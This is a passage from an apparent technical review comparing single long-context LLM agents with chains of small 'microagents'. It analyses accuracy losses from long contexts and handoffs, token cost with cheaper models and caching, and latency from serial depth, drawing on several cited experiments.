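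In the simplest version, log-loss rises linearly with context length, *g* = *g*₀ + *λc*, where *c* is the context in tokens and *g*₀ is the log-loss with no context. The other symbols are below, with values for an illustrative ledger. Here, *k* no longer means the lead in a vote, and *s* no longer means the number of steps.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative ledger |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | steps in the task (transactions) | varies |
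| *c*₀ | length of the instructions | 1,000 tokens |
| *k* | tokens each step adds to the context | 400 |
| *s* | length of the summary passed on | 300 tokens |
| *λ* | rise in log-loss per token of context | 0.000005 |
| *h* | handoff tax: log-loss added by each handoff | 0.02 |

By step *t*, a single agent has a context of *c*₀ + *kt* tokens. A fresh agent that starts from a summary and handles one transaction has *c*₀ + *s* + *k*. The difference in their log-loss is the attention tax at that step:

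*λ*(*k*(*t* − 1) − *s*).

It grows steadily, because the single agent's context grows and the fresh agent's doesn't. The handoff tax is the log-loss that comes from having a summary instead of the full history, after correcting for the shorter context. Splitting pays once the attention taxes it avoids add up to more than the handoff taxes it incurs. Summing the attention tax from step 2 to step *L* and subtracting *L* − 1 handoffs gives an advantage of

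(*L* − 1)(½*λkL* − *λs* − *h*),

which is positive when

*L* > 2(*h* + *λs*)/(*λk*).

For the illustrative ledger, that is 2 × 0.0215/0.002 = 21.5. One agent is the better choice for ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of one-transaction agents is better for longer ones. If a better long-context model lowers *λ* to 0.000001, the result is 2 × 0.0203/0.0004 = 101.5, and the crossover moves to 102 transactions. If *λ* is zero, the chain never does better because every handoff is a pure loss, as Tran and Kiela concluded.

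### How much each agent should handle

A handoff after every transaction is rarely the best way to split, though. With *m* transactions per agent, the system pays fewer handoff taxes but lets each agent's context grow a little. For long tasks, the best balance is

*m* = √(2*h*/(*λk*)).

The illustrative ledger gives √20, or about 4.5 transactions per agent, and ten with the better long-context model. The next table applies the same model to ledgers of 20 and 100 transactions, with *g*₀ = 0.002. The last column uses four transactions per agent for the steeper slope and ten for the gentler one.

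| Slope *λ* | Transactions | One agent | One transaction per agent | Four or ten per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 0.000005 | 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16% |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 87% | 64% | 88% |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 9.8% | 9.5% | 48% |

Giving each agent more transactions also lowers the task length at which splitting starts to beat one long context. With four transactions per agent, splitting is better from eight transactions, rather than from 22 with one per agent. With the better model and ten per agent, it is better from 16 rather than 102. So a fivefold improvement in how well a model handles long contexts makes one-step microagents uncompetitive on most moderate tasks, but only about doubles the length at which some kind of split is worthwhile.

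One-step agents are the best choice on long tasks only when each handoff loses less than *λk*, here about 0.2% of runs. MAKER met that condition because the next call needed only the position of the disks. A bookkeeping agent can meet it only if its designer can list in advance every fact that a later transaction might depend on. Microagents are therefore best suited to tasks whose whole state fits into a short, exact record.

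Accuracy need not fall in a straight line as length increases. It may hold steady up to some length and then fall, in which case handing off sooner doesn't help, and each agent should take as many steps as fit within that length. Or it may fall at first and then level off. Anchan and Sen give an example of this in which one-step agents never beat the single agent, but agents that take two steps each beat it on tasks of 28 steps or more.

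### What goes into a handoff

The handoff tax depends partly on the summary's length. In *TeamGym* (2026), an environment where agents with different pieces of information must make a joint decision, raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens raised the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 brought no further improvement. In Anchan and Sen's model, a designer should lengthen the summary until another token would increase the attention tax by at least as much as it reduces the handoff tax.

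A summary's content can matter as much as its length. Ao and colleagues describe a service centre with twelve appointments and enough staff for eleven. An outside provider could take one of them, and a specialist agent can report only one yes or no about the providers for one appointment. It can report whether a particular provider is free, which may finish the plan at once, or whether any provider is free, from which the coordinator can learn whether reading that appointment's record would finish the plan. The two reports are equally short and accurate, but they leave the coordinator with different work.

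The example also suggests that letting the next agent reopen the original files would be an easy remedy. An agent can't recover a missing fact by thinking longer about an incomplete summary. For the 300-line ledger, a fresh agent with access to the full bank statement could look up the refund that explains line 30 even if no summary mentioned it, as long as something prompted it to look.

### Measuring the slope

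The comparison now depends on *λ*, which varies with the task and with what counts as a failure. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b the same 100 arithmetic problems after between zero and about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. It got about 5% of them wrong at every length. But the instructions at the top also asked for the answer on its own line in a set format. The model always followed this format when the context was short, but at 63,000 tokens it broke it in 25.5% of responses, usually with the right number somewhere in the text. A program that looks for that line would have rejected all of those responses. Repeating the instruction next to the question would probably fix this more easily than splitting the task.

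Their main experiment used a task where every step depends on the history. The model kept a running balance through deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees, and holds that later transactions released. Some entries reversed a transaction from three to twelve steps earlier, identified only by its number. Memo lines padded each transaction to about 400 tokens. The same model's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000.

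The single agent worked through each ledger in one growing conversation. In the split system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next, with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. To measure the loss from each handoff, Anchan and Sen took a separate set of ledgers and ran the same five transactions twice, once with the full history and once with only a note. The loss was 0.036 per handoff. They then used only the single-agent runs and these paired runs to predict how often each system would succeed. They predicted that the split system would start to succeed more often than the single agent at 10 transactions.

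Both systems processed 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. The predictions cover every type of transaction except percentage fees, which are wrong whenever the preceding balance is wrong. The last column gives the stricter result that a bookkeeper would care about.

| Transactions | One agent: predicted, observed | Split: predicted, observed | Final balance exactly right: one agent, split |
|---|---|---|---|
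| 20 | 46%, 50% | 61%, 69% | 49%, 64% |
| 50 | 1%, 6% | 27%, 24% | 4%, 18% |
| 100 | 0%, 0% | 7%, 11% | 0%, 10% |

The split system won at all three lengths tested, and every prediction was within nine percentage points of the result. This is good evidence that the two taxes are real, since the predictions didn't use the split system's results. But all three lengths were beyond the predicted crossover, so the experiment didn't test the theory's more distinctive claim, that a single agent wins on shorter ledgers. The crossover is also uncertain, with a range of 6 to 27, and the measured handoff tax is indistinguishable from zero. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis only after all the runs were complete.

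The task also suited splitting. No reversal reached back more than twelve transactions, and each note listed the last twelve, so the notes could hold nearly everything the next agent would need. Reversals in a real ledger may reach back further. The model was small and ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and a stronger model's accuracy would probably fall more slowly as transactions were added. Both systems had the same limit per step, but the notes didn't count toward it, and at 20 transactions the split system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent. A 10% chance of a correct balance after 100 transactions is also too low for bookkeeping, and a spreadsheet could keep the balance instead.

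### Splits by machine and splits by experts

Comparisons of complete systems fit this picture fairly well. Anchan and Sen discuss *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), in which Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six frameworks that design a team of agents automatically. Self-consistency, a simple vote among several answers from one model, beat all six almost everywhere, often at less than a tenth of their cost. Many of the automatic designs were little more than self-consistency with extra steps. These results are evidence against elaborate teams but not against repeated sampling, since self-consistency itself relies on it.

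Dividing the work among agents did help on one task, where several investors' transactions were hidden in long tables of prices. An expert designed a system that gave each investor's records to separate agents for extraction and calculation, and used ordinary code to direct them. GPT-5 scored 57.0 with self-consistency and 96.5 with the expert's design, which cost 16% more. The automatic frameworks gained at most 6.6 points on the same task.

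Short contexts probably explain part of that jump, but the expert's design also supplied a correct plan and fixed code to carry it out, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The design helped weaker models much less. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 26.1 to 36.1, and GPT-4o only from 22.1 to 22.6. If a model often fails a step even with a short context, shortening the context can't help it much.

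*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "coordination tax" for the disadvantage of splitting work among agents, which have to compress what they know into messages. According to Anchan and Sen, the paper's experiments found that extra agents improved results on some families of tasks but worsened them by up to 70% on sequential planning. The planning result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that longer chains favour teams, but it makes sense if each decision in a plan depends on many earlier ones, so that any summary leaves out something important. The paper's formula for predicting when extra agents help explained only about 37% of the variation in results, so a developer would still need to test both designs on the actual task.

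### One agent with a shorter context

A single agent can get the full benefit of a short context. Once the harness replaces the history with a summary, the next call is the same as calling a fresh copy of the model with that summary. In Anchan and Sen's terms, a single agent that compresses its context every five transactions is a split system with five transactions per agent, so it avoids the same attention tax and incurs the same handoff tax.

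A few compressions can greatly raise an agent's success rate. On the illustrative ledger of 100 transactions, an agent that never compresses succeeds 0.002% of the time. If it compresses every 20 transactions, four times in all, it succeeds 5.0% of the time, slightly more often than a chain of one-transaction agents with 99 handoffs. Compressing every ten transactions raises the rate to 12%.

Several short contexts can also work better than one long one when a task has many independent parts. If a company has five bank accounts that don't affect each other, one agent that works through all five in a single context carries the first four accounts' history into the fifth for no benefit. Five agents avoid this, but so does one agent that clears its context between accounts. Anchan and Sen cite a similar method called context folding, which removes each finished sub-task from the active context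 so that a single agent can keep working on a long task.

A single agent can also choose when to compress its context. It can wait until it has resolved a difficult group of payments, whereas a chain of microagents hands over at preset boundaries. It can also keep the full history in a file and search it later. This leaves microagents with two advantages that compression can't supply: independent votes on each step, and strict limits on what each call receives and can affect.

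## The token bill of a split task, and what cheaper models save

Splitting a task usually uses more tokens than handling it in one call, because every microagent needs its own copy of the instructions and every vote generates the answer again. But the steps are short and simple, so many of them can run on a model that costs far less per token. Splitting saves money only if the lower price more than offsets the extra tokens.

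### The break-even share

Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, work out when that happens. The volume multiplier, *α*, is the number of output tokens the split system generates divided by the number a single call to a strong model generates. The price ratio, *r*, is the cheap model's price per token divided by the strong model's. If the cheap model generates a share *f* of the split system's tokens, and the single strong call costs 1, the split system costs

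*α*((1 − *f*) + *fr*).

This is less than 1 when

*f* > (*α* − 1) / (*α*(1 − *r*)).

The table applies this to a system that generates three times as many tokens as the single call.

| Price ratio | Share of tokens the cheap model must generate | Cost if it generates all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no share is enough | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | more than 83% | 0.6 |
| 0.025 | more than 68% | 0.075 |

No share is enough once *α* reaches 1/*r*. That limit is 2 for a model at half the price, 5 at a fifth of the price and 40 at a fortieth.

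Below the limit, lowering the cheap model's price further reduces only part of the bill if the strong model keeps some of the work. In this example, even a free cheap model would have to generate two thirds of the tokens for the split task to cost no more than the single call, because the remaining third is already as much text as the single call.

A massively decomposed agent can use the cheap model for every step, so *f* is 1 and the condition is *αr* < 1. Suppose each ledger line gets three votes, and each vote takes twice as many tokens as the strong model would need for that line. The volume multiplier is then 6. The split system costs 3 times as much as the strong model if the cheap model's tokens are half the price, 1.2 times as much if they are a fifth of the price, and 0.15 times as much if they are a fortieth.

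### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

Zettl and Gosmar tested the formula on 135 coding tasks that automated tests could grade. Fifty required a single function, and 85 required a class, a group of functions that share data. The strong model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the cheap one was Claude Haiku 5.5, which had one fortieth of the price. Each of six architectures ran three times on every task, for 2,430 runs in all.

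Two of the six architectures were single calls, one to Haiku and one to Opus. Another was a router, in which Haiku read the task and decided which model should do it. The other three were pipelines in which a planner, a coder and a reviewer each made one call. Two of these pipelines used Opus in every role and differed only in how the agents exchanged messages, which barely affected cost. The last used Haiku as planner and reviewer and Opus as coder.

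| Architecture | Cost, relative to one Opus call | Change in share of runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Three roles, all Opus | 3.22 | −1.5 points |
| Three roles, Opus only as coder | 1.27 | −8.1 points |
| Router | 0.18 | −22.5 points |
| One Haiku call | 0.04 | −24.2 points |

The all-Opus pipeline cost more than three times as much as the single call, and their solve rates differed by only 1.5 points, which is within the noise. Giving two roles to Haiku cut the pipeline's cost to 39% of the all-Opus cost, which was still more than the single call, and lowered its solve rate by 6.7 points.

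The mixed pipeline cost more than the single call, although the formula had predicted it would cost less. That prediction used the all-Opus pipeline's volume multiplier of 2.95, which requires the cheaper model to generate 68% of the tokens, and Haiku generated 74%. But Haiku reasoned at greater length than Opus had in the same roles, which raised the multiplier to 4.10 and the required share to 78%. A developer therefore has to measure the multiplier with the models the system will use. Input tokens, which the formula leaves out, also added to the bill. Every role needs the task description again, so the mixed pipeline used more than five times as many input tokens as the single call.

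The Opus coder accounted for 93% of the mixed pipeline's cost. That was about 1.18 times the cost of the single call, so the pipeline would have been more expensive even if Haiku had been free. Adding a cheaper model saves money only if it reduces the strong model's work. The plan didn't do that, because the coder still had to write the whole program and also had to read the plan.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from the order of the roles. The tests graded the reviewer's version of the code, so Haiku produced the final code on every task. The experiment can't separate the effect of a weak plan from that of a weak review.

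These results are good evidence against adding a planner and a reviewer to a task that a strong model can do in one call. They don't test massive decomposition, because the tasks were short and the pipelines had only three roles and no voting. None of the single calls included a long history, and splitting should help most when the history is long.

### One model for the whole task

Choosing a model for each task did better than choosing one for each role. Haiku alone solved 98.7% of the function runs, compared with 100% for Opus, at about one thirty-third of the cost per solved task. On classes, it solved only 52.5%, compared with 90.2% for Opus. Zettl and Gosmar calculated that an oracle sending each task to whichever model had solved it more often would solve 94.3% of runs at $0.0098 per solved task, half of what Opus cost for about the same accuracy.

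The oracle chooses between the two models after seeing the results, so it sets an upper limit on what a router could achieve with them. The actual router fell far short of that limit, solving 71.4% of all runs. It sent 87% of the class runs to Haiku, and nearly half of the runs it sent to Opus were on tasks that Haiku had solved every time. Haiku's initial assessment of a task was a poor predictor of whether it could solve it. A router trained on past results might do better.

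When a test can detect failures, the cheap model can try every task first and the strong model can redo the ones that fail, so nobody has to predict which those will be. Suppose both models use the same number of tokens, the cheap model's price is a fraction *r* of the strong model's, and it fails with probability *q*. The average cost is then *r* + *q* times that of using the strong model alone, which saves money whenever *q* is below 1 − *r*. A half-price model saves money if it fails less than half the time, and one at a fortieth of the price saves money even if it fails 97% of the time. On the class tasks, the average costs suggest that trying Haiku first would have roughly halved the bill. In bank reconciliation, such a test would miss many of Haiku's errors, and the bookkeeper would receive those mistakes.

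Neither method requires splitting the task. Anyone who argues that microagents save money by using cheap models has to show that splitting tasks saves more than sending them whole to the same models.

### Why a long context is expensive even with caching

Prompt caching, also called prefix caching, makes it cheaper to resend an agent's history. The provider stores the intermediate results the model computed for the beginning of a prompt. When a later prompt starts with exactly the same tokens, the model reuses those results and the provider charges less for those tokens. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, reconstructed 600 runs by coding agents and simulated an ideal cache, which would have supplied 98.6% of the input tokens. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, as they assume, a cost estimate that ignores caching is about seven times too high. If the cache works only 75%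 as well as it could, the estimate is 2.4 times too high.

The discount makes a long context cheaper, but each call is still billed for the entire history. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the total cost grows with the square of the number of turns.

The next table shows this for the 300-line ledger at Opus and Haiku prices. As before, each transaction adds 200 tokens to the single agent's history, 100 of which the model generates. A microagent gets a 600-token prompt, also generates 100 tokens, and votes three times on each line. The last row is a single call that receives 30,000 tokens of files and writes out all the matches.

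| Design | Input tokens | Output tokens | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 300 turns, no caching | 9 million | 30,000 | $37 | $0.92 |
| One agent, 300 turns, cached | 9 million | 30,000 | $4.40 | $0.11 |
| Microagents, three votes per line | 540,000 | 90,000 | $4.00 | $0.10 |
| One call for everything | 30,000 | 30,000 | $0.70 | $0.02 |

With the same model in both designs, voting microagents cost about as much as one agent with caching. But at 1,000 lines on Opus, the single agent would cost about $43 and the microagents about $13, because only the single agent's cost per line keeps rising. That difference is modest compared with the fortyfold cost gap between Opus and Haiku. The strongest financial argument for microagents is therefore that they may make Haiku accurate enough to replace Opus.

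A single call is the cheapest design in the table, if the model can be trusted to get the whole ledger right. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 maths problems, each of which needed the previous answer. A chain took 35,124 input tokens when each call received the full history, 3,217 when separate calls received only the previous answer and a second call checked each result, and 1,311 when one call handled the whole chain. The separate calls got all 70 final answers right, compared with 67 for full history and 65 for the single call. On the development problems, caching reduced the excess of full history over separate calls from about elevenfold to threefold.

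The separate calls cost less than using the full history and were slightly more accurate. But the three scores were close, and only the separate calls had a checker, which may explain their perfect score. Each step also depended on only one number, so a short prompt could include everything the step needed.

### When to hand work to a cheaper model

Caching changes the price that a cheap model has to beat. Suppose a coding agent runs a test and gets back a long log. A cheap model could shorten the log before it enters the strong model's history. The cheap model has to process the log once, at its full input price. In return, the strong model avoids paying its cached price for the removed text on every later turn. For a very short summary, Kumar and Pandey's rule is to delegate when

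turns remaining > cheap model's input price / strong model's cached price.

The length of the log cancels out, leaving only the ratio of the two prices. Haiku's input price is $0.10 per million tokens and a tenth of Opus's is $0.40, so the ratio is 0.25 and a single remaining turn is enough.

The savings in Kumar and Pandey's data were still small because the typical tool result was only 118 to 286 tokens long. Summarising nearly all of the results would have saved 11–19%, and cutting them short would have saved just as much. Summarising only the longest results lost money for two of the four combinations of model and harness, since such results were rare and often came too late in the run for the savings to cover the cost of the extra call.

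The cheap model could also take over a whole turn, with the full history. But it can't reuse the strong model's cache, so everything that came before is billed at full price. This saves money on input only if the cheap model's full price is below the strong model's cached price, which here means a price ratio under 0.1. At a ratio of 0.2, processing the history costs twice as much as it would with the strong model, even though the cheap model's price per token is 80% lower. Microagents have almost no history to resend, so a decomposed system can switch between models freely, which a single agent with a long context mostly can't do.

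A single agent may save the most money by taking fewer turns. In Kumar and Pandey's sample, the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), and the average length of tool results explained 4%. Cost rose roughly as the number of turns to the power 1.23. Turns and cost are partly linked by definition, because cost is a sum over turns, and Kumar and Pandey didn't test whether agents could succeed with fewer turns. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks could reward shorter runs, whereas a chain of one-step microagents has a fixed number of steps.

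### More findings for the same money

A large enough saving can make up for information lost in handoffs. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models a team in which agents at the bottom gather findings, such as facts or test results, and pass summaries up to one agent at the top. Yield is the expected number of findings that reach the final answer. Integrity is the probability that nothing false has entered the top agent's context, which is the only context that lasts for the whole task.

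Given the same findings, a team can't have a higher yield than a single agent, because each summary can only lose information. To estimate the loss, He used 600 research runs from production systems. When a search returned exactly one result, the agent's next turn mentioned it 57% of the time. In a separate set of 1,012 annotated multi-agent runs, about one instruction in 16 led to work that missed the instruction's purpose. By these figures, adding a second tier of agents keeps only 54% of the findings. This probably overstates the loss, because it counts search results that the agent rightly ignored as lost.

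Integrity improves because the top agent takes in fewer items. If 100 findings each have a 1% chance of being wrong, a single agent that takes in all of them has a 37% chance of receiving no errors. A top agent that takes in ten summaries has a 90% chance. This assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than one finding, which seems to overstate the team's advantage.

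He then compares the two designs when they use the same number of tokens. In 6,567 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, total input tokens grew as the number of turns to the power 1.39, which is slower than the square because these agents compress their history. That growth is still fast enough that two tiers with shorter contexts can gather more findings with the same number of tokens. By He's formulas, the designs break even when the single agent gathers 403 findings. A two-tier team gathers about 1,040 with the same tokens, but loses enough of them that both deliver the same number. The team delivers more only above that point.

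The model predicts this crossover, but no one has observed it, and He's other estimates of the model's inputs put it anywhere from 145 to 570 findings. These figures compare tokens, not dollars. If cost in dollars rises only as the power 1.23, as in Kumar and Pandey's data, the same formulas put the crossover at around 10,000 findings. That figure is rough because Kumar and Pandey studied different agents, but it suggests that caching considerably favours the single agent. The median session took in only 22 tool results with Claude Code and 40 with Codex, so most current work falls well below all of these crossover estimates.

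Handoff losses affect the crossover even more than the cost exponent does. If handoffs lost nothing, as in MAKER, He's formulas would give a crossover of about 12 findings instead of 403. A team that summarises research can't avoid such losses, so the crossover for research is a poor guide to tasks with a short, exact state.

### How small can the model be?

The case for cheap models in agents goes back to a 2025 position paper, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, which argues that agents mostly repeat a few specialised tasks with little variation, and that small models are good enough for many of these calls and necessarily cheaper. Systems that also need general conversation can combine several models. A survey from later that year, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), recommends using small models by default and large ones as a fallback for cases such as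 complex reasoning over several facts or safety-critical judgments.

Results since then support a narrower version of the argument. MAKER ran on a small model, and Haiku nearly matched Opus on single functions. But Haiku failed almost half the time on classes, which are routine work for a programmer. The argument holds where steps are easy for the small model, and that has to be checked for each kind of step.

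The cheaper a small model is, the less accurate it has to be. On MAKER's million-step puzzle, a strong model with an error rate of 0.01% needs about two calls per step. For the same money, a half-price model gets four calls, which is enough only if its error rate is below about 0.4%. A model at a fifth of the price gets ten calls and can be wrong 10% of the time, and one at a fortieth of the price gets 80 calls and can be wrong about a third of the time. These figures assume that calls are equally long and errors are independent. Zettl and Gosmar's results on coding tasks suggest that errors often aren't independent. The tasks divided into those Haiku could do and those it couldn't, and 80 votes wouldn't help with a task that the model consistently gets wrong.

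Small models may also need narrow calls more than large ones do. In *Agent Capsules*, Ray (2026) reports that when a developer merges several agents into one call to avoid resending their shared instructions, the agents lose access to their tools, and smaller models tend to give one shallow answer instead of doing each agent's job properly. Ray's system therefore merges calls only when quality holds up. It makes the separate calls cheaper by giving each agent only the earlier results it depends on and by putting shared text at the start of the prompt, where the provider can cache it. On a pipeline of 14 agents, it merged no calls and still used 51% fewer input tokens than a hand-built version, with slightly higher quality. So the cost of splitting a task depends a good deal on how carefully the system is built.

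Measuring how splitting a task affects token use requires running both designs on the same tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. All entries used the same model, but tasks involving maintenance work orders took about 244,000 tokens, while questions about forecasting models took about 35,000. The underlying benchmark has 99 scenarios for single agents and 42 others for several agents. If one group of scenarios used twice as many tokens on average, it could easily be because that group contained more work orders.

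## Latency and the steps that must wait for one another

The time a split task takes depends mostly on its serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the previous result. If every step takes equally long, the task can't take less time than its serial depth multiplied by the time per step, however many calls run at once.

In *AgentBalance*, Cai, Ning and Liu (2025) represent a team of agents as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to those that receive its messages. Serial depth is the number of agents on the longest path. They note that deeper chains also mean more calls and longer prompts, so delay and cost tend to rise together. In their opening example, a team of reasoning models costs $2.00 and takes 505 seconds. They put the practical limits at about $0.50 and 100 seconds.

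### What can run at the same time

Votes on one step can run in parallel because they all answer the same prompt. Independent branches of a task, such as separate bank accounts, can also run in parallel. Successive steps can't overlap when each needs the result of the one before. In the 300-line ledger, suppose 270 lines have an obvious match and the other 30 depend on each other in a chain. The harness can send the 270 all at once and then the 30 in turn, which makes 31 rounds of calls. At four seconds a round, that takes about two minutes, compared with 20 minutes if all 300 lines ran one after another.

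Meyerson and colleagues conclude that running time grows only in proportion to the number of steps, even though longer tasks need more votes per step, because votes can run in parallel. But each step must wait for the slowest vote it needs. Suppose a call usually takes five seconds, but one in 20 takes 15. A single call then averages 5.5 seconds. With three votes, at least one is slow 14% of the time, and the average rises to 6.4 seconds. The harness could send five calls and stop when the first three answers agree. Slow calls would then delay only about 0.1% of steps, but the developer would pay for two extra calls per step. Ignoring the slowest answers may not hurt accuracy, since MAKER's longest answers were the most error-prone.

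Disagreement between votes also causes delay. At MAKER's error rate, the first three votes disagree on about 0.7% of steps, which then need another round. A model that is wrong 10% of the time needs a lead of eight votes, and its first eight answers are all correct only 43% of the time, so most steps would need a second round unless the harness sent extra calls in advance. An inaccurate model can slow a run down even if its tokens are cheap.

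The harness can avoid most of this waiting by provisionally passing on the first answer while it collects the other votes. At an error rate of 0.22%, it would have to go back and correct an answer about once every 450 steps, so the run would take little longer than one without voting. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment, still have to wait for the vote to finish.

### A million steps in sequence

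The 20-disk Towers of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 steps, which must run one after another if each step starts from the position that the previous step returned. If an answer averages 538 tokens, a step takes 5.4 seconds at 100 tokens per second, and the whole chain takes 65 days. At 1,000 tokens per second, the chain takes 6.5 days. The assumed average is between the 256 tokens of the shortest answer that Meyerson and colleagues print and their cut-off of 750.

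These figures leave out the time to start each call. Half a second per call would add six days to either run and nearly double the length of the faster one. Faster generation therefore helps a chain of tiny steps less than it helps a model writing one long answer.

MAKER's run may not have taken nearly this long. Meyerson and colleagues report that the system drew at least three answers in parallel for each step, but they give neither a running time nor a schedule for the whole puzzle. Because the prompt supplied the strategy, they could work out every correct position in advance. This let them send many steps to the provider as a batch in their preliminary tests of error rates, which saved time and money.

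The evidence is mixed on whether the full run executed its steps one after another or all at once. The published algorithm passes each new position to the next step, and an animation shows the steps finishing in order. But the paper reports the results by voting round, with a count of how many of the million steps were still undecided after each one. Results would naturally take this form if every step had started at once, though the researchers could also have regrouped the results of a sequential run.

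The claim about accuracy holds either way, because if every step gives the right answer from the right starting position, a sequential run would have passed the right position along at every step. But the experiment can't show how fast a sequential run would be. Few practical tasks would allow the same shortcut. An agent working through a ledger, for example, can't know which entries will be left after transaction 200 until it has processed the first 200.

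### Why a cheaper pipeline can still be slower

Zettl and Gosmar give a condition for time that resembles their condition for cost. As before, *α* is the volume multiplier and *f* is the share of tokens that the cheap model generates. The ratio *w* is the strong model's speed in tokens per second divided by the cheap model's. The last term, *θ*, is the extra fixed delay from starting more calls and passing messages, as a fraction of the time the single strong call spends generating. The pipeline is faster than that call when

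*α*((1 − *f*) + *fw*) + *θ* < 1,

or, if *w* is below 1, when

*f* > (*α* − 1 + *θ*) / (*α*(1 − *w*)).

The cost condition uses the price ratio *r* instead of *w* and has no *θ*. The time condition is stricter whenever there is some fixed delay and the cheap model's speed advantage is no larger than its price advantage. In the experiment, Haiku's speed advantage was much smaller than its price advantage. It generated about twice as many tokens per second as Opus (244 against 115), so *w* was 0.47. With Haiku in every role, the cost condition allowed up to 40 times as many tokens as the single Opus call, but the time condition allowed only about 2.1 times as many, even with no fixed delay.

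Both three-role pipelines exceeded that limit. The table compares their measured times with what the formula gives when *θ* is zero. All figures are relative to one Opus call.

| Pipeline | Output tokens | Time by the formula, without fixed delay | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus in every role | 2.95 | 2.95 | 3.24 |
| Opus only as coder | 4.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 |

The close match suggests that nearly all the delay came from generating more text. Longer outputs also limit how much time a cheap model can save when it works alone. A single Haiku call cost 4% as much as an Opus call but took 79% as long, because Haiku wrote more.

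The protocol, the software standard for messages between agents, added only 7.2 milliseconds per handoff. The pipeline had three handoffs, so the protocol accounted for 0.11% of its running time of about 20 seconds. All the agents ran on one computer, and messages over a network would take longer. Zettl and Gosmar calculate that a delay 100 times as long would still add only about two seconds to the pipeline. In a chain of 300 microagents, however, that longer delay would add 3.6 minutes.

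The condition also assumes that the agents run one after another. When calls overlap, only the tokens on the longest path affect the time, so three parallel votes take only as long as the longest one. The next table applies this to the 300-line ledger, using the measured speeds of the two models and assuming that each call takes half a second to start. Opus writes 100 tokens per line, and each Haiku vote uses 200 tokens.

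| Design | Calls in sequence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One Opus call for all 300 lines | 1 | 4.4 minutes |
| One Opus agent, one line per turn | 300 | 6.8 minutes |
| Haiku microagents, every line in turn | 300 | 6.6 minutes |
| Haiku microagents, 270 lines at once | 31 | 41 seconds |

If every line depends on the one before it, microagents are about as fast as an agent that takes one line per turn, and slower than a single call. They are much faster only when most lines are independent. Splitting the work into larger pieces would also give much of that speedup. Five parallel Opus calls could share the 270 independent lines and a sixth could then match the other 30, which would take 74 seconds in all. An agent trained to launch sub-agents in parallel could do the same.

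### Teams that save time and teams that lose it

*FinSAgent* (Chi, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about companies' filings with the US securities regulator. Up to five agents search the filings at the same time for general, numerical, market, legal and company information, and an orchestrator combines their answers. The system took 38 seconds per question, compared with 71 for a team that answers in two successive rounds and 155 for one that holds four successive stages of debate.

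The parallel system used only 15% fewer tokens than the two-round team but took 47% less time, so much of its speed advantage probably came from running agents side by side. Its parallel pass took 23.5 of the 38 seconds. The other 14.5 seconds were spent choosing agents, dividing the question, searching and writing the final answer, and adding more agents to the parallel pass wouldn't shorten those stages. Chi and colleagues report an average of 50 seconds before the first word of the answer appears, which is longer than the reported total of 38 seconds, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Their timings compare teams only with other teams, so they don't show that any team was faster than a single agent.

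Merging agents can also save time, because each separate call has its own fixed delay. In a pipeline that Ray tested on Claude Sonnet, three groups of agents took 445 seconds in total with separate calls and 253 seconds with merged ones. Some of that saving may come from less thorough work, since the merged analysis fell below Ray's quality threshold. Ray also reports that merging slowed a group with only one agent from 17.6 to 50.6 seconds. But the merged times for the other two groups are both exactly double 50.6 seconds, which suggests that all three times come from dividing one total rather than timing each group.

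In the contest for equipment-maintenance agents, Patel and colleagues found that coordinating several agents added a fixed delay that didn't show up in token counts, whatever prompts the teams used. However, this finding, like their token counts, comes from comparing different kinds of task.

A design can use fewer tokens but have greater serial depth. In Zhao and colleagues' chains of 16 maths problems, separate calls with short prompts used about a tenth as many input tokens as keeping the full history did. But a second call checked each answer, so if the next problem has to wait for that check, the chain is 32 calls deep instead of 16.

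### How long can the user wait?

The table shows how many dependent steps fit into three assumed waiting times, again with 538 tokens per step and no startup delay for each call.

| Use | Acceptable wait | Steps at 100 tokens per second | Steps at 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reply | 1 second | 0 | 1 |
| Interactive coding | 1 minute | 11 | 111 |
| Overnight job | 8 hours | 5,400 | 54,000 |

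For voice agents, Zettl and Gosmar consider time a tighter constraint than cost, because the user waits through every handoff before hearing a reply. The message protocol is fast enough for conversation, but running a chain of roles for every reply may be too slow. Even on the simple coding tasks in their experiment, the median time was 2.8 seconds for a single Opus call and 13 seconds for the all-Opus pipeline.

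Interactive coding allows longer waits. On the class tasks, the same pipeline took a median of 26.6 seconds, compared with 8.4 for the single call. A programmer might accept the extra 18 seconds for more reliable code, but this pipeline's code was no more reliable.

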